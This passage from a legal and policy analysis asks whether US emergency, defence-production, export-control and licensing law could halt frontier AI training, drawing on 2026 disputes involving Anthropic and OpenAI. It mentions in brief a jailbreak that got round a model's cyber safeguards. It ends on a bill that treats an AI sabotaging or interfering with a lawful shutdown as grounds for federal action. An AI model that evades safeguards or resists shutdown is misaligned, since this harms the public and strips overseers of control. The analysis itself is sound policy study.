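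IEEPA also has an exemption for information. Congressman Howard Berman wrote it in 1988 to protect trade in publications, films, posters, records and similar materials, and Congress extended it in 1994 to information in any format. Two federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. Rinehart (2024), in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, cites the exemption as one reason emergency powers would be hard to use against computer programs.

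The exemption protects the movement of information across borders. A developer could use it to fight an order against releasing a model to foreign users, since model weights are a file and a model's answers are mostly text. It would do little to protect a training run that took place entirely in Texas. Export-control law has its own rules on releasing technology to foreigners, and it avoids some of these limits on what a president can order.

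### Trading Iranian assets for hostages

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) is the closest precedent for making private interests give way to a negotiation. In November 1979, Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Ten days later, President Jimmy Carter used IEEPA to freeze about $12 billion of the Iranian government's assets. Dames & Moore, an American engineering firm, sued in California to recover about $3.4 million from Iran's atomic energy agency for studying possible sites for a nuclear power plant. The court attached Iranian bank assets, which meant holding them in case the firm won.

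The two governments settled the crisis in January 1981 with Algeria as mediator. Iran released the hostages, and the United States promised to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran, cancel the attachments and release the frozen assets. American claimants could take their cases to a new tribunal in The Hague, with $1 billion of Iranian money set aside to pay awards. Carter issued the orders on his last full day in office, and Ronald Reagan confirmed them a month later. By then Dames & Moore had won its case but could not collect, so it sued the treasury secretary, Donald Regan.

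The United States had to hand over the assets by 19 July, so the Supreme Court moved quickly, hearing the case on 24 June and ruling for the government on 2 July. Justice William Rehnquist's opinion considered the president's two actions separately. One was cancelling the attachments and moving the assets, which was easy to uphold because IEEPA's text covers both. Rehnquist wrote that Congress had meant frozen assets to serve as a "bargaining chip" for the president.

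Suspending the lawsuits was harder to justify. A claim in an American court is not foreign property, and the justices found no statute that specifically authorised suspending one. They upheld the suspension because presidents had been settling Americans' claims against foreign governments since 1799, and Congress knew about the practice, had passed laws to support it and had never tried to stop it. Rehnquist stressed that the decision was narrow.

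A president planning a halt would cite Dames & Moore v. Regan before any other case. Dames & Moore had done nothing wrong, but it could not enforce a court judgment because the United States needed a deal with Iran. The Court also accepted that a president may hold something of value to trade later.

Halting AI developers would differ from Carter's actions in serious ways, though. Carter froze Iranian assets as a bargaining chip, while a halt would idle a cluster owned by an American company. No president has a history of idling American industries during talks while Congress looked on. Dames & Moore also had some warning, because Treasury rules had made its attachment revocable from the start, and the tribunal gave it another way to collect. An AI developer that lost six months of training would get neither. The Court was also protecting a finished agreement that had already brought the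 hostages home, whereas a halt would come at the start of the talks, when nobody could know whether they would produce anything.

The Court later refused to extend its claims-settlement precedent in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), describing claims settlement as a narrow category backed by long, unbroken practice. President George W. Bush had told Texas courts to comply with an International Court of Justice judgment about Mexican prisoners. The justices agreed that the United States had a treaty obligation to comply, but held that the president could not turn it into domestic law on his own. A president still negotiating an agreement would not even have a treaty to enforce.

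### What the Defense Production Act allows

The DPA is a better fit for domestic training because it requires neither a foreign interest nor a declared emergency. Congress passed it in September 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. Four of its seven original titles have lapsed, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. One of the lapsed titles, Title II, let the president requisition equipment and condemn property in return for compensation. It expired in 1953, so a president can no longer use the DPA to take over a data centre and idle its training cluster.

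Title I contains most of the remaining compulsory powers. According to its text on the official government site govinfo, a president can give some contracts priority over others "to promote the national defense" and make capable companies accept them. For the same purpose, he can decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and attach whatever conditions he thinks necessary.

Government departments routinely use the priority power. Officials cannot use it to forbid a training run, but they could use it to fill the machines with other work. If the government ordered computing time on every frontier cluster, the owners would have to serve that order first, and the government would have to pay them. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, a million chips would cost $48 million a day, or about $17.5 billion a year, and Congress would have to provide the money.

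Allocation would be more direct. A government lawyer could argue that chips are materials, cloud computing is a service and a data centre is a facility. The president could then allocate the largest clusters to inference and scientific work, on condition that nobody used them for frontier training. The Institute for Law & AI describes a similar scheme, in which officials would allocate chips only to companies that met licensing requirements, or order other companies to put different work first. The institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I and thinks it unlikely.

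The president would also have to make two findings before he could use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The first is that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence. The second is that the government could not otherwise meet its defence needs without causing significant disruption and hardship in that market. AI chips may well be scarce, but both findings depend on the government needing the material for defence, and a halt would leave the chips idle or move them to office work.

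A carefully drafted order might avoid the need for the findings. They concern materials, so the president could instead allocate facilities such as data centres. He could also name ten companies in the order and argue that he was not controlling general distribution. Agency rules would also restrict allocation. The Energy Department's rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, allows allocation only when priority orders would not secure enough supply for defence or would badly disrupt the civilian economy. It also forbids making anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An administration could amend such a rule, but until then a company could cite it in court.

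The Defense Production Act's definition of national defence covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure (Mehra 2025, *Executive Orders on AI*). It does not list diplomacy. Congress has widened the definition several times, and presidents have used the Act for such things as baby formula and meat-packing plants. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the Act as a general-purpose tool that administrations of both parties use to intervene in the economy.

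The DPA's power to gather information may be the most useful one in the first days of a halt. Section 705 lets the president demand records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Joe Biden's 2023 reporting order, since revoked, apparently relied on it. The section remains, and officials could use it to compile a register of clusters while they looked for authority to stop them.

### Could a president use allocation to forbid?

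The case for a DPA halt begins with the allocation power, because allocating something scarce to one use denies it to others. The War Production Board closed the country's nonessential gold mines in October 1942 under a wartime statute with almost the same allocation clause. In October 1950, a few weeks after the DPA became law, officials banned the construction of new places of amusement to save building materials. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency cited the allocation power when it stopped companies from exporting masks and gloves without its approval.

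(The Institute for Law & AI wrote that no administration had used allocation since the Cold War. Rozenshtein counts the redirection of medical supplies under Trump and Biden as a use of these powers, and the rule on masks supports him.)

A government lawyer could also argue that frontier models now threaten things the Defense Production Act is supposed to protect. The committee that coordinates the Act's use has issued guidance that Title I can help prevent or respond to terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. The Institute for Law & AI noted that researchers connect frontier AI with all four. The 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which happened after the Institute wrote this, would make the connection to cyberattacks much easier to prove.

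The historical examples are imperfect precedents for halting AI development because each order moved resources to a use the government considered more urgent. The Board closed the gold mines so that miners would dig copper. The building materials went to defence projects and the masks to American hospitals. A halt for diplomatic reasons would not supply anyone with anything. Mehra, writing for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that the Act's declaration of policy, structure and repeated wording all concern making critical goods available.

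The Institute for Law & AI considers it legally dubious to claim that the DPA can be used only to promote production, never to restrict it. But it was defending Biden's reporting requirement, which is much milder than a ban. It also says that officials used the priority power during the pandemic to stimulate production, not to prevent or regulate it. Rinehart found no clear provision in the DPA for stopping a domestic AI system, and thought Congress would probably have to write one.

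The lack of a clear provision matters more since *Learning Resources*, the tariff case. An order that idled one of the country's largest industries would clearly invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine. The government would reply that the DPA expressly grants power over industry, and that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in his *Learning Resources* dissent. Both arguments have some merit. But the more the government stressed diplomacy to avoid the doctrine, the harder it would be to fit the order within the Act's definition of national defence.

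A court would therefore be more likely to uphold a halt ordered for safety than one ordered for talks. If officials could show that frontier training was endangering power grids or hospitals, a judge might accept allocation as a way of protecting critical infrastructure. The order would then depend on the danger, so a developer that fixed the problem could ask the court to release it from the order, even if the talks were still going on.

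### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In early 2026 the government threatened to use Title I against an AI developer. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those restrictions but now wanted its AI contracts to permit "any lawful use".

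In an article published the next day, Rozenshtein considered two demands Hegseth might make. The first was for the existing model without the contractual restrictions. Rozenshtein thought both sides would have a respectable argument about that, though the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favoured the government. The second was for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the model's own safety restrictions, which he thought would look much more like forcing a company to create a new product.

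It is unclear whether the DPA lets the government compel a company to make things it does not normally make. Some federal agencies have taken the view that it does. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, disagrees. Rozenshtein quotes him as arguing that if Congress intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Commerce Department's rules also let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

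The deadline passed without a DPA order, so no court ruled on how far Title I extends to AI. The administration instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

A halt order would avoid the new-product problem because it would not require a company to supply something it does not sell. But the Pentagon wanted an AI service for military use, which is close to the Act's original purpose, while a halt order involves no contract to prioritize and no product to deliver. Rozenshtein warned that demands get harder to defend the further they move from priority access to existing products, and a ban on development is very different from such access.

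If the president issued the order anyway, the companies would probably obey under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to do this, because ignoring a DPA order is a crime. The maximum fine is only $10,000, but executives would take the maximum prison sentence of a year seriously. The Act also protects a company from damages if it breaks a contract to comply, so a developer might prefer a DPA order to an improvised one.

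Baker observes that a power like this can give the government enough leverage to get a result through consultation, without invoking the law. A president might get further by mentioning Title I in a meeting and asking the companies to agree to a pause than by ordering one. The DPA has a separate provision for voluntary agreements that could shield the companies from antitrust law.

### The expiry date

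A halt under the DPA would also depend on Congress keeping the Act in force. The Act was due to expire in September 2025, and that November Congress extended it to 30 September 2026 in a stopgap funding law (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Another stopgap, which the president signed on 2 September 2026, extended it to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026; GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*).

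The Act was therefore still in force in early December 2026, but was due to expire within days. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on 30 November that lawmakers expected to pass another stopgap, and that the White House had suggested one lasting until 31 March. They had not agreed on a stopgap by 3 December. Congress had let the Act lapse before, in 1990, and it was not in force during the Gulf War. According to Mehra, President George H. W. Bush used an executive order to imitate some of its provisions.

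Short renewals of the Act would be awkward for a president in the middle of talks. Each one would give the companies a chance to lobby for an amendment exempting AI, and a rival government could wait to see whether the American halt survived the next deadline. The president could veto a bill that ended the halt, but would have nothing to veto if Congress let the Act expire.

A longer renewal might come with new limits. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would extend the main powers to September 2031. It would also restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public-health emergencies, though a president could still use it by declaring an emergency. A bigger obstacle to a halt is a clause that would limit control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day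 extension, according to the text on Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. If a court applied that limit to a halt, the halt could last about eighteen months at most. The Senate had no companion bill in August.

### Wartime power over communications

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close radio stations in a national emergency. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States, he can also close facilities for wire communication. The second condition might not be hard to meet, because the country was at war with Iran in late 2026.

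Using the section's emergency power to close the cables into a data centre would cut off customers, but the chips inside could go on exchanging data over the building's internal links. To close those links too, the government would have to persuade a judge that they were themselves a communication facility. The Institute for Law & AI puts this power among its less promising options even for ordinary oversight of AI.

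### The statutes compared

| Statute | Trigger | Reach over domestic training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | The president's declaration, which he must renew each year | None by itself | It only opens powers in other statutes |
| IEEPA | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Little, because the property must involve a foreign interest | American companies own most of the chips and models |
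| DPA priority orders | The president's judgement that a contract promotes national defence | Indirect, by filling clusters with government work | The government has to pay for the computing |
| DPA allocation | The same judgement, plus findings about scarcity if the order controls a material's general distribution | The widest on paper, since it covers materials, services and facilities | Congress wrote it to supply defence needs, and it expires on 11 December 2026 unless renewed |
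| Communications Act, section 606 | An emergency for radio; a state or threat of war for cables | Can cut a data centre's outside connections | Training can continue inside the building |

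## What did the June 2026 export order against Anthropic show?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and within hours nobody could use them. The department relied on export-control law, which does not require a declared emergency. But the order only restricted the use of finished models, and a halt during talks would have to stop companies from making new ones.

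### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that might help an attacker. A person close to the company said in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

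Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

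The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company complied by switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it did so because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed on sale.

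Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that he also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June, after 18 days of controls, he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

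### What the two sides said about the danger

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but he did not set out the evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that made a cyber weapon operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and the company refused.

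Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that officials had described it only verbally. It later confirmed that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to at least eight other models, including some from competitors, and all of them completed it. These findings come from the company's own tests of its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position within two days of the order.

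Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The company meant this as a criticism, but a government that wanted to block releases could apply the standard for that purpose. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so officials could probably find a jailbreak in any new product. This would still only block releases, and a judge might ask why officials had suddenly become so strict.

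The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to future models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology with military uses. Congress gave it this authority in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS sets the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations. It usually publishes a rule or adds an item to a control list, and affected exporters then apply for licences.

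An is-informed letter is faster because it takes effect immediately. In it, BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Officials have often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, sometimes before issuing a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

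Lutnick cited two provisions, which the law firm behind Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
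- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second provision concerns foreign military intelligence, so it fits poorly with an order that also covered people with no apparent link to it, such as a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave publicly known grounds for concern about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

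The order applied inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing controlled code to an engineer from India in San Francisco legally counts as exporting it to India. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

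Lutnick's letter also covered "in-country" transfers, which in the regulations means moving an item within a single foreign country, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The term therefore does not cover transfers within the United States.

### Does answering a prompt release technology?

Even if Fable 5 was controlled technology, the government still had to show that answering a customer's question counted as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering probably did not count. The customer gets text back, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on the company's servers. The essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

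BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown lists three advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

The government would probably respond by citing distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a Chinese laboratory could reproduce much of Fable 5 this way, Commerce could argue that providing access to the model gradually transfers the technology. Anthropic would find this awkward to dispute because it has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' capabilities.

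The essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, answering prompts should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

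The analogy is strong for a single customer but weaker for an organised distillation campaign, because distilling a model may cost much less than training one from scratch. Even so, a real risk of distillation would justify limiting bulk use by suspected laboratories far more easily than banning every foreigner.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a model's answer might itself be technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer might qualify if it helped someone build a controlled hacking tool. Anthropic clearly does release its models' answers. But the Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any type of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help anyone make.

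In November 2026, Commerce claimed more power over remote access by limiting the advanced chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as an apparent expansion of the authority of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which used to say that providing computing capacity was outside its rules. The new rule still depends on a chip having gone abroad, so it would not help the government against a developer that uses its own chips in Texas.

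### What became of the lawsuit and the letter from Congress

No court ruled on the order. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company with staff in Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act, and invoked IEEPA's exemption for information.

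Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, Legion's lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Legion no longer had an injury for the judge to remedy. Both sides are left uncertain because Commerce can send a similar letter at any time, and the next company to receive one can make the same arguments.

Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June and asked for answers by 26 June. They asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether rival models had the same abilities, and what would persuade Commerce to lift the control. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they read section 4817 as requiring (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

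It is unclear whether Commerce ever answered in writing. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, addressed some of the same points at a House hearing in July. He said the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the technical assessment came from a different part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His reported answers did not make clear whether rival models had faced the same test.

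### Could the same power stop training?

Anthropic could keep training while the order was in force. It trained the new classifier during those 18 days, and nothing in the order prevented its American staff from working on a successor to Fable 5.

A different letter could come closer to restricting training. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. Commerce could require every frontier developer to get a licence before releasing weights or training code to a foreign person, and then refuse every application. The effect on training would depend on how much of the work foreign persons were doing.

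| What the developer does | Would such a letter forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Sends weights to its London office | Yes, as an ordinary export |
| Lets a Canadian engineer on a work visa open the weights in San Francisco | Yes, as a deemed export, if weights count as technology |
| Lets the same engineer read the training code | Yes, if the letter covers source code |
| Lets the same engineer send prompts to the model | Disputed, for the reasons above |
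| Lets a Canadian with permanent residence open the weights | No |
| Has US citizens start a training run in Texas | No |

Suppose a team of 100 loses 40 members who are foreign nationals without permanent residence. If the team's output is proportional to its size, a six-month project would take ten months. The delay could be longer if those 40 include the only people who understand some part of the system. But a training run already in progress would hardly slow down, because it is mostly automated computation that a small crew can supervise. The letter would have more effect on research and on preparing the next run.

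The company could also move citizens and permanent residents over from its product teams, or let foreign researchers design experiments without access to the weights while an American colleague ran them. Commerce could reply that describing the results to those researchers also releases technology. Officials would then have to separate controlled know-how from ordinary conversation about machine learning, much of which covers material that companies and universities have already published.

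Even a letter that worked perfectly could not stop a team made up entirely of citizens and permanent residents. Such a team releases nothing to a foreign person, so it needs no license. Commerce can decide who receives a technology, but this law doesn't let it forbid Americans to create one. At best, the letter would slow the whole industry without stopping any company.

The burden would also fall more heavily on developers with many foreign staff, allowing competitors with few to gain on them. Google DeepMind, based in London, might be unable to share weights made in the United States with many of its own researchers. Rozenshtein warns that such controls could exclude the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government, and drive away foreign talent in the longer term. Some of those researchers might go to work for the country on the other side of the talks.

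A weights order would have a firmer legal basis than the June letter did, but that basis has gaps. The Biden administration had put the weights of advanced models on the control list as entry 4E091. BIS formally removed that entry in November, along with a related rule for certain foreign-made items, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Commerce would have to restore the entry or rely on individual letters again. A company could also argue that weights resemble object code, since computers run them and people cannot read them. The Harvard essay and Rozenshtein both treat weights as technology, so a judge might well reject that argument, but no court has considered it.

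Diplomacy would at least be a more natural reason for an export control than for an order under the Defense Production Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justified the November chip rule by "national security and foreign policy interests". The provisions Lutnick cited in June are narrower, so a letter based on them would have to describe a threat to national security or a risk of diversion to military intelligence, even if the president's real purpose was to help his negotiators.

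### How OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 without an order

On 26 June, the day Commerce eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but, at the government's request, released them at first only to a small group of partners. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, officials approved access for about 20 organisations, one at a time. OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default", but agreed to it as a short-term step. Quartz (2026) reported that the public release began on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

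The government had therefore delayed a second company's product by 13 days without using any legal power. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces the arrangement to voluntary testing agreements that began in 2024. It notes that the president's executive order on AI, signed on 2 June, expressly states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

It is hard to know how voluntary the delay was. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best products for two weeks. In July, Kessler told the House that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they avoided the executive order's review process. Lawyers at HSF Kramer also doubted that the process was really voluntary, because export controls might follow a refusal.

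Combining a request with export controls might affect training more than either could alone. Officials can ask a company to stop training, even though export-control law doesn't let them order it to. They could add that if the company refused, it might need licences before foreigners could use its current models. Most developers would take that threat seriously because it would put their foreign revenue at risk. But the government would then be using a power over exports to get something Congress had not authorised, and a company willing to sue could make that its main argument.

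### Speed, reach and durability

The June order was very fast. Kessler explained that BIS can send an is-informed letter without the interagency process it uses for licence applications, which involves the State, Defense and Energy departments. Officials did not have to find data centres or inspect chips, because Anthropic controlled the servers and switched the models off itself. But some of that speed may have come from skipping a process that the law required. If the House members were right about what section 4817 requires, a judge could have struck down at least part of the order for that reason.

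The order's reach was much weaker. Lutnick named two models from one company, and competitors kept selling theirs, including some that Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein reported that the government did not plan similar controls on comparable models. Commerce could send letters to ten developers in one afternoon, but under section 744.22 it would need a reason to think each company's models might reach foreign military intelligence. That is harder to show for a model that does not exist yet. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control-list entry based on technical criteria. That would treat all developers alike but still apply only to exports.

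This kind of letter has no expiry date, so in theory it could outlast any negotiation. Commerce can also lift the restriction as easily as it imposed it, which makes it useful for bargaining. But the June order was under pressure from the start. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Rozenshtein thought the government itself wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the US AI industry.

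Eighteen days is also a poor guide to how long a diplomatic halt would last. Anthropic could end the dispute by fixing a specific fault, but no classifier would end a halt that depended on Beijing signing an agreement. In the meantime, the company could still sell its older models and work on new ones. It might have gone to court if the order had also stopped its research.

A second order might not even stop Americans from using a model. During the episode, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If it can tell which users are foreign nationals, it could block them and keep serving everyone else.

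## What would a law written for the purpose need, and how close are legislatures?

Congress wrote the emergency and export statutes for war supplies, foreign assets and goods leaving the country. A president who used one of them to stop AI training in Texas would first have to argue that it applied. A new statute could avoid that argument by naming the work it covers and listing diplomacy as a reason to stop that work. No legislature has passed such a statute, but governments regularly pause activities that they license, and two older American statutes let presidents restrain private parties for about three months.

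### Why licensing makes stopping easier

An American company can train any model it likes unless a law forbids it, so the government needs a special reason to step in. Under a licensing system, the government could simply withhold approval.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use aviation, medicines and nuclear power to show how this might work for AI. (Scher works at the same institute as Barnett.) An aircraft maker needs Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approval for a design, then a separate approval to manufacture copies. A drug company deals with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from early research through human trials to monitoring after the drug goes on sale. A nuclear reactor needs a construction permit and an operating licence. For AI, Mark and Scher consider requiring approval for training, for releasing weights and for giving customers access.

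The rule for drug trials could easily be adapted to training runs. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application with the FDA, and the trial can begin 30 days later unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". An AI developer could file a similar notice before a large run, and the government would have a month to block it without declaring an emergency.

A licensing agency can also stop a whole industry's new projects at once. In June 2012, a federal appeals court threw out the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis of how the country would store reactor waste. That August, the commission stopped issuing final licences that relied on the analysis and did not resume for about two years. The applicants had done nothing wrong, and nobody had to show that their reactors were unsafe.

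A country with AI licensing could suspend approvals in the same way on the day talks opened, but the regulator would need a reason its statute recognised. American nuclear law lets the commission refuse a licence that would harm "the common defense and security" or endanger public health. If an AI licensing law mentioned only safety, the regulator would have to invent a safety reason for a diplomatic halt.

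Suspending approvals does not stop work that a regulator has already approved. Existing reactors, for example, kept running after August 2012. A ban on using a product may also not stop a company from making it. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, but Boeing kept building the aircraft until January 2020, when it had about 400 in storage. AI developers could also stockpile unreleased models if a regulator blocked only releases.

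An AI regulator would therefore need the power to suspend existing approvals too. Perez notes that many safety regulators can stop an operation by direct order, and cites the aviation and mining statutes. Officials who enforce workplace-safety law have to ask a federal court to order a stop.

Mark and Scher conclude that the US Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could license AI, and that ordinary rulemaking might be too slow to keep up with the technology. Licensing might be ready for negotiations several years from now, but a president who wanted a halt next spring would need a simpler measure.

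### An 80-day injunction and a 90-day freeze

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets a president interrupt a strike or lockout while bargaining continues, if the stoppage affects all or much of an industry and would endanger national health or safety. The president first appoints a board of inquiry to report the facts. The attorney general then asks a federal judge for an injunction, which the judge can grant only after agreeing that the danger exists.

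The injunction lasts 80 days. The two sides bargain for 60 days with help from federal mediators, and the board of inquiry then reports the employer's last offer. The National Labor Relations Board has 15 days to hold a secret ballot of the workers on that offer and five more to certify the result. The attorney general must then ask the court to lift the injunction, and the workers can strike again. If there is still no settlement, the president can only report to Congress and recommend a new law.

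President Dwight Eisenhower used the Act against a steel strike in 1959. The Supreme Court upheld the injunction that November because the strike was delaying defence projects, and the two sides settled in January before the 80 days ran out. The delay does not always lead to a settlement. West Coast dockworkers went back to work under an injunction in October 1971 but walked out again in January 1972.

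The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 was much broader. It let the president issue whatever orders he thought appropriate to stabilise prices, rents, wages and salaries, without having to show that any company had misbehaved. Richard Nixon had said he did not want this power, but on 15 August 1971, exactly a year after signing the Act, he used it to freeze nearly all prices, rents and pay for 90 days. The main exemption was for raw farm products.

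A meat-workers' union sued because the freeze blocked a pay rise its members had already won. A federal court upheld the Act in October 1971, partly because it read the law as requiring broad fairness among the people covered. Nixon, not Congress, had limited the freeze to 90 days, and when the time was up he replaced it with a system of wage and price controls. Congress kept extending the Act until it expired in April 1974.

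A standstill law could copy its time limit and automatic expiry from Taft-Hartley. Congress fixed the length in the statute, a judge has to approve the order, and the order ends on schedule even if the president wants it to continue. The 1970 Act is a better model for the trigger and the coverage. Nixon could act for a national purpose without first having to find a danger, and because the freeze covered almost every company at once, few could gain on their competitors.

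Both laws burdened the people they covered less than an AI halt would. Workers under an injunction still earn wages, and companies under a price freeze still sell their products. The union and the employer can also end their dispute by signing a contract. AI developers would have to stop their most valuable work, and they would have no part in the talks that could end the halt.

Congress can also legislate after a crisis begins. On 28 November 2022, President Joe Biden asked it to prevent a national rail strike by imposing a labour agreement that several unions had rejected, and he signed the law on 2 December. A president with support from both parties might get a short standstill law almost as quickly. But the rail law imposed terms that negotiators had already written, and there is no agreed legal definition of the AI work that a halt should cover. Having a draft ready would help.

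### The bills in Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the federal government explicit power to shut down AI systems. It would cover a system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company would also have to offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year to be covered. On a literal reading, the bill might not cover a model released this year until next year, though officials could correct this because the bill lets them update its definitions.

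The Homeland Security Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it;
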